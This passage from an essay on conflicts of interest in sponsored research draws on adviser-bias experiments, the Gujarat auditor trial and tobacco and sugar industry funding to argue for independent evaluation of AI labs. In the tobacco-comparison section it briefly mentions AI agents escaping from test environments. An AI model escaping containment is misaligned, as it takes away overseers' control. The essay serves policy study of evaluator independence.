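The private estimates matter most because they seem to reflect what the advisers believed. An adviser who exaggerates to a client may be doing what the client wants, but these advisers had nothing to gain by exaggerating to the experimenter and lost money if they did. They also underestimated how much their role had swayed them. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, but both groups were some $3 million to $4 million away from the professors' figure.

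Moore and colleagues also varied how the advisers were paid. Some got a fixed $9, some got a share of the client's gains, and some could hope for up to $10 of future business from the client. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private estimates, and the advisers on a fixed fee were biased too. But with only 56 advisers spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of pay.

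That result bears on one condition in the letter AI researchers published in September 2026, that an evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings. The condition removes an obvious temptation to skew findings, but if the experiment's result holds for AI evaluators, one working for a lab on a flat fee could still come to share the lab's views.

In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser got the fixed fee and the researchers varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some first chatted with them about their home towns and hobbies. Again the differences were not significant. Advisers who never met their clients erred in the client's favour by $1.4 million on average, and the others by $3.5 million. That gap would be important if it were real, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The advisers were also overconfident,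 as 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure but only 25% were.

These advisers had argued for a client before anyone asked them to be impartial. METR's staff don't start by making the case for a lab's model, so the experiments apply less directly to them than to a lab employee who helps prepare a model for release and then writes about its risks, or to a professor who presents a chip maker's products and then reviews a paper about them.

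### When disclosure makes advice worse

Nearly all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah). Disclosing an adviser's interest is meant to make people trust the advice less and to make the adviser behave better. An experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) gave reasons to doubt both effects.

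Cain and colleagues asked participants to guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only from a distance, with help from advisers who had looked at it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When the guessers learned of this interest, they generally discounted the advice less than they should have, and advisers whose interest was disclosed could exaggerate more. According to Cain and colleagues, disclosure can make advisers feel they have done their moral duty, since the other person has had fair warning, and it can lead them to exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

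Together, the two effects can leave people worse off than they would be without disclosure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24 and the guesser believes it, so the guess is $4 too high. With disclosure, the adviser says $28 and the guesser, now more suspicious, subtracts $2, so the guess is $6 too high.

Later work partly supports this. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied the two mechanisms further and describe both as ways disclosure can make advice more biased. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again but gave the advisers reputations to protect, which is closer to a real market. They also conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

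Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps, or at least that feedback, penalties and social norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the favourable experiments are often unrealistic because they make it too obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the argument is good. People can ignore an adviser they know is lying, but it is much harder to judge how far to discount the advice of a sincere expert. Moore's private estimates suggest that many conflicted experts are sincere.

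The advisers in these experiments were strangers who gave advice about a jar in a single laboratory session. AI safety researchers publish under their own names for decades, and colleagues with no tie to their sponsors may read the work closely. Reputation and expert criticism should both limit exaggeration, but they do little to help a minister or journalist who reads one report and doesn't know how to interpret the funding disclosure at the end.

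These experiments do not justify keeping ties secret, because they measure only what happens between one adviser and one listener, and disclosure has other uses. No one can count ties, or compare the papers of tied and untied researchers, until the ties are disclosed. A researcher who knows that a tie will become public may decide not to accept it. Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath also shows how badly people react when a sponsor is disclosed late.

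### Whether readers discount sponsored research

Unlike the coin-jar guessers, who trusted conflicted advice too much, doctors may trust it too little. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, asked 269 American specialists in internal medicine to read summaries of three trials of three made-up drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, changing features such as sample size, length of follow-up and number of dropouts. They also varied whether the summary identified the funder as a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or did not mention funding.

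The doctors were good at spotting weak trials, and they had more confidence in rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs they tested. But for a trial of any given quality, industry funding lowered their opinion of its methods, their confidence in its results and their willingness to prescribe the drug. The doctors had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, according to a summary by NEJM, which published the study.

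Two later randomised trials with other doctors didn't find the same thing. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that this information had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a trial among Dutch psychiatrists, used a fictitious antipsychotic drug. Disclosing industry funding had no detectable effect on how reliable or relevant the psychiatrists thought the drug trial was, although they were more critical when its result was positive.

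The studies' findings may differ because doctors in different countries and specialties think differently about drug companies. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) also points out that the American doctors knew the trials they were shown weren't real and that the researchers were studying how doctors react to funding. Some may have shown the scepticism they thought a good doctor should have. A finding of no large effect doesn't rule out a small one, but after these two trials it would be unwise to assume that readers automatically discount sponsored work.

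The Dutch psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or took company money found the trial more credible, while those with more scientific experience found it less credible. Because the company ties were not randomly assigned, their association with credibility could reflect influence or selection.

When two trials look equally rigorous on paper, a doctor still has some reason to prefer the one whose funder had no stake in the result. The selective sharing model shows that a trial's summary can't include the number of other trials the sponsor ran and withheld. Kesselheim and colleagues worried about the scepticism they found because they think a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard. That would be right if readers could see everything relevant in the summary.

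The same reasoning applies to an AI lab's report that its model passed a safety test. Even if the test is excellent, readers don't know how many other tests the lab ran. But discounting all company-funded research equally would also be a mistake, because it would punish a company as much for paying for a large, careful study as for a bad one. If a company registered its planned tests in advance, readers would have a reason to trust the good ones.

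### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. By custom, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator to test what would happen if that arrangement changed.

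The old system worked badly. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. Auditors reported about 85% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. When independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same factories, they found that about 56% were. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors put 73% of factories just under the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

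Gujarat already had formal safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even with these rules, a factory could take its business to a more lenient auditor.

The study covered 473 factories, and the researchers drew lots to place about half of them under new rules. These had four elements:

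| Element | How it could make auditors more honest | Evidence of its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors at random | A factory could not shop for a lenient auditor or drop a strict one | None |
| A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit | The fee covered the real cost and didn't depend on pleasing the factory | None for the pool; some evidence that extra income alone wasn't the cause |
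| Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings, unannounced | False readings carried a risk of discovery | Tentative, from checks at factories under the old rules |
| In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more | Honesty paid directly | Suggestive, from a jump in reported pollution when the bonus began |

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The gap between what auditors reported and what the colleges found shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Auditors were still not fully honest, placing 39% of factories just under the limit for smoke particles when the colleges put only 14% there.

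The researchers introduced the elements as a package and had too few factories to test each one separately, so the random assignment supports a conclusion only about the package. Conclusions about the individual elements rest on weaker evidence and on reasoning about incentives.

There is no separate evidence on the effect of random assignment, but the package probably would not have worked without it. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning customers, and an occasional recheck might not outweigh that incentive. A central pool without random assignment would leave the incentive in place. Random assignment alone might also have failed, since an auditor paid 24,000 rupees could not afford to take all the samples.

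It is easy to overrate the higher fee. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at factories under the new rules than at factories under the old ones, and the difference was about as large as in the study overall. This counts against the idea that the new rules attracted better auditors. It also counts against the idea that more money alone made firms more scrupulous, because they could have spent it on honest work everywhere. The extra fee of about 21,000 rupees made honest work affordable but was not a windfall, since Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the samples properly cost an extra 26,000. The other elements of the new rules gave auditors a reason to do that work.

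The evidence on rechecks comes from late in the second year, when the colleges also made unannounced visits to factories under the old rules. Auditors in this group began reporting more accurately just after the colleges rechecked one of their clients. At factories under the new rules, where auditors already expected rechecks, a recent visit made no difference. This pattern is consistent with auditors responding to the risk of discovery, but Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

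The researchers based the bonus on auditors' accuracy. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000. Reported pollution had been falling at the factories under the new rules, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The researchers did not randomize the bonus separately, so something else that changed at the same time might have caused the jump. Auditors under the new rules had already been reporting more pollution than other auditors from the start of the first year, so the bonus can't explain the whole difference.

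The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the cuts. They had the most to fear because the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a factory's electricity, for readings many times over the limit.

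### Applying the experiments to AI safety

The Gujarat experiment suggests that paid evaluators can be independent. Auditors were still paid to inspect factories, but changing who chose, paid and checked them removed most of the false reporting. The experiment also gives reason to doubt that professional standards are enough when the company under inspection picks its inspector, as Anthropic and OpenAI do now.

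Part of the Gujarat design would transfer directly to AI evaluations. A second team can retest whether a particular model helps with a particular cyberattack, much as an engineering college can measure the same chimney again. Repeating a randomly chosen fifth of an evaluator's tests might be enough to keep it careful. The second team would need the same version of the model, the same safeguards and enough compute, all of which only the lab can currently provide. The rechecks in Gujarat usually came within a couple of weeks, while a lab may change its model several times between evaluations.

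A forecast can't be rechecked in this way. The absence of a catastrophe would hardly show that an evaluator's forecast was right, just as it would hardly confirm Huang's 0% estimate of extinction risk, so it would give no basis for an accuracy bonus. Moore and colleagues used a panel of professors in place of a true value, and the lab could similarly ask a second team to judge the same evidence without seeing the first team's answer. A large disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement would be less reassuring if both teams depended on the same lab for access, because they might share a bias.

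Evaluators could also break a large forecast into smaller ones that can be checked within months, such as whether agents will pass a certain hacking test by March. A good record on these would make an evaluator more credible, but it wouldn't show that the evaluator is good at predicting something that has never happened.

Incentives can also fix the kind of dishonesty the auditors showed. Some of them were making up numbers and presumably knew it, so rechecks and bonuses gave them a reason to stop. Moore's advisers were trying to be accurate and still failed, even though they could earn money for accuracy, but $3 is a small reward. The people who evaluate AI labs probably resemble the advisers more than the auditors. Nobody has caught METR or Apollo Research inventing a result. If the danger is that sincere evaluators gradually come to share a lab's view of acceptable risk, paying them for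 accuracy may do little. Having someone other than the lab choose them, and moving them between labs, would be more useful.

Moving evaluators between labs has drawbacks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and an evaluator would need a lot of time to understand an AI lab. The Gujarat study had 34 to 42 audit firms to draw from each year, but only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. Some of these are so specialised that random assignment could assign biologists to study deceptive agents. Labs would also object to letting a rival's former evaluator read their research plans.

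The factories cleaned up because a regulator was reading the reports and could close plants. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten. An honest evaluator of an AI lab mostly informs the lab and the public, and the lab can carry on as before unless rules attach consequences to the report.

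## Sponsored research on tobacco, drugs, sugar and crops

Company-funded research has a much longer history in medicine and public health than in AI. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared thousands of sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways. Lawsuits have forced companies to release internal documents about what they wanted from the scientists they paid. Critics of the AI industry cite this history, especially the tobacco industry's, to argue that company money will distort safety research.

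### Reviews of passive smoking

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) used 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 to test whether people who review the same evidence in the same years reach similar conclusions, whoever pays them. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what the study was testing. Barnes and Bero also recorded which authors had taken tobacco money or participated in industry-sponsored activities.

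Authors with tobacco ties wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Ten of the other 75 (13%) reached the same conclusion. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero calculated that the odds of reaching this conclusion were 88.4 times as high for reviews by authors with tobacco ties.

BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) reported that authors with industry ties were 88 times more likely to find no harm, which misreads an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. Of the reviews with industry ties, 29 of 31 (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of 75 (13%) of the others, so tied reviews were about seven times as likely to find no harm. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here they were 29 to 2 for tied reviews and 10 to 65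 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 94 before any adjustment. The odds ratio is uncertain (its 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 477) because only two tied reviews reached the opposite conclusion.

A review's quality didn't predict its conclusion, so even a careful reader couldn't have identified the industry's reviews by their poor quality. Readers usually couldn't find out who had funded a review either, because three-quarters of the articles didn't disclose their funding, according to the BMJ.

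It is less clear how the industry got these results. The sample included papers from symposia on passive smoking, and taking part in an industry-sponsored event counted as a tie. A company that organises a symposium can invite people who already doubt the danger, so it doesn't need to change anyone's mind. Barnes and Bero suspected that the industry was trying to fill the literature with favourable reviews.

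### Authors' ties in a dispute over heart drugs

In March 1995 the researcher Bruce Psaty told a medical meeting that calcium-channel blockers, a fairly new and expensive type of blood pressure drug, were associated with more heart attacks than older, cheaper drugs. Manufacturers attacked the finding, and doctors argued about it in the journals. Stelfox et al. (1998), in *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, sorted the people who wrote these articles by their position and asked them about their financial relationships with drug companies. Sixty-nine answered.

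| Position on the drugs | Authors | Tied to a maker of the drugs | Tied to any drug company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 24 | 23 (96%) | 24 (100%) |
| Neutral | 15 | 9 (60%) | 10 (67%) |
| Critical | 30 | 11 (37%) | 13 (43%) |

These percentages give the share of authors with each opinion who had financial ties. Grouping the authors by their ties instead shows how well a tie predicted an opinion. Of the 43 authors with ties to a maker, 23 (53%) supported the drugs and 11 (26%) criticised them. Of the 26 without such a tie, only one supported them and 19 (73%) criticised them.

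The last column is harder to explain. The critics had fewer ties of every kind, even to the makers of rival drugs. If companies simply bought good opinions of their own products, authors paid by those rivals should have been especially critical. Perhaps doctors who work with drug companies come to think well of new drugs in general, or perhaps the companies all seek out the same well-known specialists. Stelfox et al. asked about ties only after the articles had appeared, so they couldn't tell whether the tie or the opinion came first.

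Biases from competing funders may therefore not cancel out. Rival chip makers, for instance, all want to sell more compute.

### Biased results from well-run trials

Drug trials provide the largest body of evidence on the funding effect. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, published the results as *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*.

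Company-sponsored studies found the sponsor's product effective 27% more often than other studies did, and drew favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. If half of independently funded trials found a drug effective, a 27% increase would mean that about 64% of company-funded trials did. The effect is much smaller than in the passive smoking reviews, but the estimate comes from a far larger sample.

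To judge how well the trials were run, Lundh and colleagues also checked whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly, kept track of them and reported every outcome they had planned to measure. Company-sponsored trials were no worse on any of these points and were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Their results still favoured the sponsor more often than those of other trials.

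The choice of comparison may explain part of this. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of company-funded trials, most of which compared a drug with a placebo, a different dose or another drug from the same company. Even a flawless trial of this kind can't show whether the drug works better than the cheaper one a doctor would otherwise prescribe.

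Reporting can also introduce bias after a sound trial. In company-sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the results about 17% less often than in other studies, although only six papers had examined this. Lisa Bero, who worked on both this review and the passive smoking study, said there was no validated way to detect such "subtle but systematic biases", according to the University of Sydney (2017). *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that sponsors can affect results by how they frame a question, run a study and report it, even when the methods meet high standards.

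Companies may also get better results for a fairly innocent reason. They spend years on laboratory work and small trials before paying for a large trial, and they drop most of the drugs that look poor. Public funders may prefer to test drugs that doctors have real doubts about. Honest companies would then report more successes than public funders. This could explain a good part of the 27%, though the Cochrane review can't separate it from bias. It doesn't explain why the companies' conclusions matched their own results less well.

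For AI, this means someone could check every step of a lab's safety test, find nothing wrong and still be misled by the choice of test. For example, a lab might show that its model does little to help a beginner make a dangerous virus, when the greater worry is how much it would help a trained biologist.

The size of the funding effect varies widely between subjects. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* found that three of four reviews of artificially sweetened drinks sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry sponsorship, a 17-fold difference based on only four sponsored reviews. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* reports an analysis of nutrition research that found just 3.2% more positive findings in industry-funded studies. It would be a mistake to apply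 any of these figures to AI. Much safety research resembles laboratory science more than drug trials, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about the effects of industry funding in laboratory science.

### Which questions sponsors pay for

Alice Fabbri and colleagues looked at how companies affect which questions researchers study, whereas all of the studies above compare answers to a question already chosen. They found 36 relevant studies, covering industries that included tobacco, food, medicine and biotechnology, according to Freudenberg (2018), in *Defining Appropriate Roles for Corporations in Public Health Research and Practice*.

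Nineteen of the studies compared the topics of research funded by different sponsors and found that companies tend to favour work on things they can sell (University of Sydney, 2018). Seven used internal company documents, which described how industries had reshaped whole fields by funding topics that supported their legal and political positions. The other ten asked researchers, who were generally aware that sponsorship could influence their priorities.

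Fabbri's separate study of research funded by Coca-Cola and Mars found that about 40% of the projects concerned physical activity and only 10% concerned highly processed food. Physical activity does affect health, and a food company may fund research on it because it wants to help. But if most of the money for obesity research came from companies like these, scientists would learn much more about exercise than about soft drinks.

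*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several authors who concluded that commercial ties had not significantly skewed academic agendas. It criticises both sides of the debate for relying on case studies or on interviews and surveys, because researchers may not notice outside influence on their own choices. Fabbri and colleagues reviewed many kinds of evidence without calculating an average effect, so their review can't show how large the skew is.

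### The tobacco industry's research council

The tobacco industry used research funding more deliberately than any other industry with a comparable public record. In the early 1950s, evidence was mounting that smoking causes lung cancer. John W. Hill, the head of a large public relations firm, convinced the heads of the big American cigarette companies that they would do better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 they set up a research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

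The council funded real science. By 1994 it had awarded nearly $225 million to about 1,000 researchers and was one of the largest private funders of medical research in the United States. It boasted of having supported Baruj Benacerraf's Nobel Prize-winning work in immunology, according to *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry*.

Good science helped the tobacco industry because much of it was about other causes of disease. Genetics, for example, was central to the council's programme. Research showing that some people inherit a tendency to develop cancer could be correct and still make cigarettes look like only one cause among several. A company could then say that scientists needed to learn more before anyone acted. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the industry set out to create a scientific controversy and needed academics with conflicts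 of interest to do it.

Besides awarding ordinary grants, the council sponsored secret research at the direction of the companies' lawyers and groomed scientists as possible defence witnesses, according to Dunnington (2025) in *The Perniciousness of Tobacco Industry-Funded Research*. Dunnington is a doctor and a long-standing critic of tobacco funding. People who knew only about the ordinary grants would have had a much better opinion of the council than people who also knew about the rest.

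Internal documents also provide a rare example of influence rather than selection. Philip Morris paid for a review of the causes of sudden infant death syndrome, and *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compared the review's drafts with the published version. The first draft concluded that exposure to smoke was an independent risk factor both before and after birth. Philip Morris executives commented on the draft and met its author. The published version put more emphasis on smoking during pregnancy and played down secondhand smoke after birth. The company had feared that worries about children would lead to smoke-free homes and workplaces.

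The author and the evidence were the same in both versions, so selection can't explain the change. Authors sometimes change their minds for good reasons after reading comments, and this is one review out of many. But the executives' comments show what happened much more clearly than any comparison of published papers could.

Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) reported that researchers were receiving tens of millions of dollars a year from the industry, much of it for basic biomedical research. An expert panel had recommended in 1994 that the US government stop funding cancer centres that accepted tobacco money, and a handful of institutions had banned it. Many scientists who took the money, such as geneticists with council grants, could truthfully say that nobody had interfered with their work, but the companies still used the programme as a whole to suggest that the causes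 of cancer were an open question.

The tobacco settlement of 1998 dissolved the council. In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that cigarette companies had deceived the public for 50 years and "suppressed research", according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that her ruling also barred them from rebuilding the council. Philip Morris said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

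### The sugar industry and a 1967 review

The sugar industry founded its own research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco committee. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) noted in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* that the committee later hired the foundation's first scientific director.

The best-known case concerns a review of diet and heart disease that Harvard nutritionists published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. In 2016 Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz described internal documents showing that the Sugar Research Foundation had paid the researchers about $50,000 in today's money, suggested the review's aim, supplied articles for it and seen drafts. The review did not mention the foundation. According to *In defense of sugar*, it stressed doubts about the evidence against sugar and overstated how certain the evidence against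 saturated fat was.

In 2018 the historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disputed this account in *Science*. They pointed out that industry commonly funded nutrition research in the 1960s and that journals didn't yet require authors to disclose it. The Harvard researchers already thought saturated fat was the main problem, and they had also taken money from the dairy industry, which had nothing to gain from that view. On this reading, the foundation hired scientists who agreed with it and got the review they would probably have written anyway.

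The historians make a good case that the sugar industry funded researchers who already held views it liked, rather than influencing their conclusions. However, the journal's readers in 1967 could not have known that a sugar industry body had helped to plan the review and had read it before publication. The sponsorship also doesn't show that the review was wrong about fat, since later research with other funding has continued to link saturated fat to heart disease.

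Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017), in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies*, examined documents on animal experiments sponsored by the sugar industry. Early results suggested that sucrose, or table sugar, might be linked to an enzyme associated with bladder cancer. The industry foundation funding the work ended its support before the experiments were finished, and the results were never published. The industry's trade association said the project had run late and over budget during a reorganisation. The foundation may have stopped for those reasons or because of the early results, but in either case other scientists lost the chance to check them.

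The sugar industry also helped set a public research agenda. By the late 1960s it could hardly deny that sugar causes tooth decay, so it funded work on a vaccine against decay and on enzymes that break up dental plaque. When the US dental research institute planned a national programme on decay, the industry sent it a report. According to the 2015 study by Kearns and colleagues, 78% of that report appeared in the institute's first call for research proposals, and the programme's priorities left out research that might have harmed sugar sales.

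A chip maker could do the same openly by telling a government which safety problems seemed most urgent. Much of its advice might be sensible, because its engineers know a lot about the subject. But officials would need to notice what the advice left out, such as research on whether developers should use less compute.

### Novartis and Berkeley

The closest precedent for a company funding a whole university department is an agreement that Novartis, a Swiss drug and agriculture company, signed in November 1998. Its agricultural research institute in California promised $25 million over five years to the Department of Plant and Microbial Biology at the University of California, Berkeley. The department had approached several companies and chosen the offer it liked best. About a third of the money covered the university's overheads. Professors who signed a confidentiality agreement also got access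 to the company's private genetic data.

In return, Novartis got the first right to negotiate a licence for about a third of the department's discoveries. That share depended on how much of the department's funding came from Novartis, so it could include discoveries from publicly funded research. The company also got two of the five seats on the committee that divided its money among the professors. It could read papers before publication and ask for a delay while it considered applying for patents.

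Critics feared that Novartis would steer the department towards profitable crops, keep findings secret and buy publicly funded discoveries cheaply. Berkeley's academic senate wanted an outside review, and a team from Michigan State University led by the sociologist Lawrence Busch published one in 2004.

The reviewers found that most of these fears had not come true. The department's professors still chose their own topics, and many used the money for basic research that would have been hard to fund elsewhere. Graduate students got better financial support. There was no sign that Novartis's two committee members had forced their preferences on the other three. The company took options on a few discoveries but licensed none of them. The agreement also did less good than its supporters had hoped.

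The most serious problem involved Ignacio Chapela, an ecologist in a different department of the same college, who had publicly opposed the agreement. In 2001 he co-wrote a paper in *Nature* reporting genes from engineered crops in native Mexican maize, and the journal later said the evidence hadn't been strong enough to justify publishing it. Berkeley denied him tenure in 2003, although his department had voted heavily in his favour. The reviewers concluded that the agreement had played a role in the decision, whether or not the decision was justified. Berkeley gave him tenure in 2005.

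Reading the papers the agreement funded would not have revealed this. Chapela studied what engineered crops might do beyond the fields where they were planted, which is much closer to safety research than the work of most professors in the department, who studied how plants work. A university with a large grant from a chip maker could similarly leave its grant holders alone while making life harder for a colleague who criticised the company.

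The Berkeley case is weak evidence that such agreements are harmless. Novartis merged its agriculture business into a new company, Syngenta, in 2000. Syngenta soon closed the institute that had signed the agreement, and the agreement was not renewed when it ended in 2003. A sponsor that had stayed interested in the department, or had found a very valuable discovery there, might have used its rights more aggressively. The reviewers recommended that universities avoid company agreements that cover entire departments or large groups of researchers.

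Nvidia's gifts to universities are larger, and its joint laboratory with KAIST in South Korea goes further than the Berkeley agreement by combining funding with internships and joint appointments. People could argue about the exact terms of the Berkeley agreement, such as two seats out of five and a third of the discoveries, but Nvidia's announcement of its UK grant gives no comparable details.

### How far the tobacco comparison fits AI

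Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, argues that AI companies could follow the tobacco industry's example. These companies do much of the research on AI safety and have become more secretive about it since 2020. If policymakers wait for solid proof of harm, companies can delay regulation by not looking for proof or by keeping it to themselves. She doesn't claim to have found an AI company running anything like the tobacco council.

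*The perils of ignoring history* similarly compared food with tobacco. It found that the products and industries differ in important ways, but that the companies took significantly similar actions in response to evidence of harm. Comparing companies' actions is more useful than asking whether chatbots are like cigarettes, and it allows the comparison to hold on some points but not others.

The best argument against comparing AI sponsors to tobacco companies is that the comparison implies a fraud for which there is no evidence. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes internal documents showing that tobacco companies knew their products caused cancer and addiction while they told the public otherwise. Nobody knows whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and no document has shown that an AI company was privately certain of one while publicly denying it.

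This is a good reply to the accusation of fraud, but it does little to answer the accusation of bias. Most sponsors of drug trials believe in their drugs, and their trials still favour those drugs. The reply is also weaker for harms that a company can already measure, such as its agents escaping from test environments, because the company could know how often this happens long before anyone else.

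Some AI sponsors also differ from tobacco companies by publicising the dangers of AI. It is hard to imagine a cigarette company in 1960 whose chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down and whose head of health research said there was no plan to make smoking safe. Hiscott accepts this limit to the comparison, but suggests that lab leaders may emphasise the risks to look like the only people who can manage them. That may be true of some of them, but it makes her theory harder to test, since a lab then looks self-interested whether it plays the danger up or down.

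The tobacco companies also acted together, funding a single council and wanting the same answer. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accuse one another of misleading the public and compete over open models, so they would find it difficult to run a joint campaign to spread doubt. They could still share an interest in particular questions, as the chip makers do over limits on compute.

The comparison with tobacco may understate the problem in AI, because AI companies have more control over the evidence. Tobacco companies couldn't stop epidemiologists from linking smoking to cancer, since the research needed only patients, questionnaires and death records. A safety researcher who wants to study a private model needs the lab's permission, and often someone else's compute as well. AI labs could therefore keep outsiders ignorant more easily than cigarette companies could, even without funding misleading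 studies.

AI safety research also lacks the comparable studies that made the Cochrane review possible. Trials of a blood pressure drug test much the same thing in similar patients, so researchers can pool them and compare results by sponsor. Safety studies use different models, tests and definitions of danger, and the models change every few months. Even shared benchmarks can mislead. Hiscott cites reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public ranking, different from the one it released. If company-funded safety research were 27% more favourable to its sponsors, this would be very hard to demonstrate at present. An honest lab accused of bias would find it equally hard to prove its critics wrong.

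Needless alarm about AI would do much more harm than needless alarm about cigarettes, because AI may help to cure diseases, whereas cigarettes offer society almost nothing. Defenders of AI companies can rightly point this out, and it is a reason to want accurate safety research. Who funds that research still matters, just as doctors consider who paid for a drug trial even though drugs are extremely valuable.

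It took decades to learn what tobacco companies wanted from the scientists they funded. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* points out that outsiders can examine how the industry produced its research only because millions of pages of internal documents became public. Researchers published the first study based on such documents in 1995, more than 40 years after the companies founded their research committee. The lack of similar documents from AI companies is therefore only weak evidence in their favour. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make some of that company's internal records public much sooner.

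## Rules and institutions meant to protect independence

Internal documents showing what a sponsor wanted usually become public only after the research has had its effect. Rules about who chooses, pays and checks researchers can limit a sponsor's power from the start. Other industries have tried such rules for decades, with mixed results, and researchers and lawmakers are now adapting them for AI.

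### Shared funding for air pollution research

In 1977 the US Clean Air Act began to require vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The industry was on poor terms with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and each side produced studies to defend its position, according to *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022). In 1980 the industry and the EPA founded the Health Effects Institute, which Greenbaum later led, to do research that both could trust.

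The EPA usually pays half of the Health Effects Institute's core budget, and vehicle and engine makers pay the other half. The agency gave it $25 million for 2015–2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The sponsors agree on the members of the board and suggest priorities for a research plan that the institute renews every five years, but they don't choose the studies. The board appoints one committee to select projects by competition and another to review the results, and it doesn't need the sponsors' approval for either. The institute publishes all results, along with the reviewers' comments, and takes no position on policy.

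Its best-known project concerned two studies of air pollution and death rates. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of about 552,000 adults found a difference of 17%. In 1997 the EPA used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles. Critics in industry and Congress attacked the studies and demanded the data, which the researchers had collected under a promise of confidentiality. The findings would be expensive for the owners of fossil-fuel power plants, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*.

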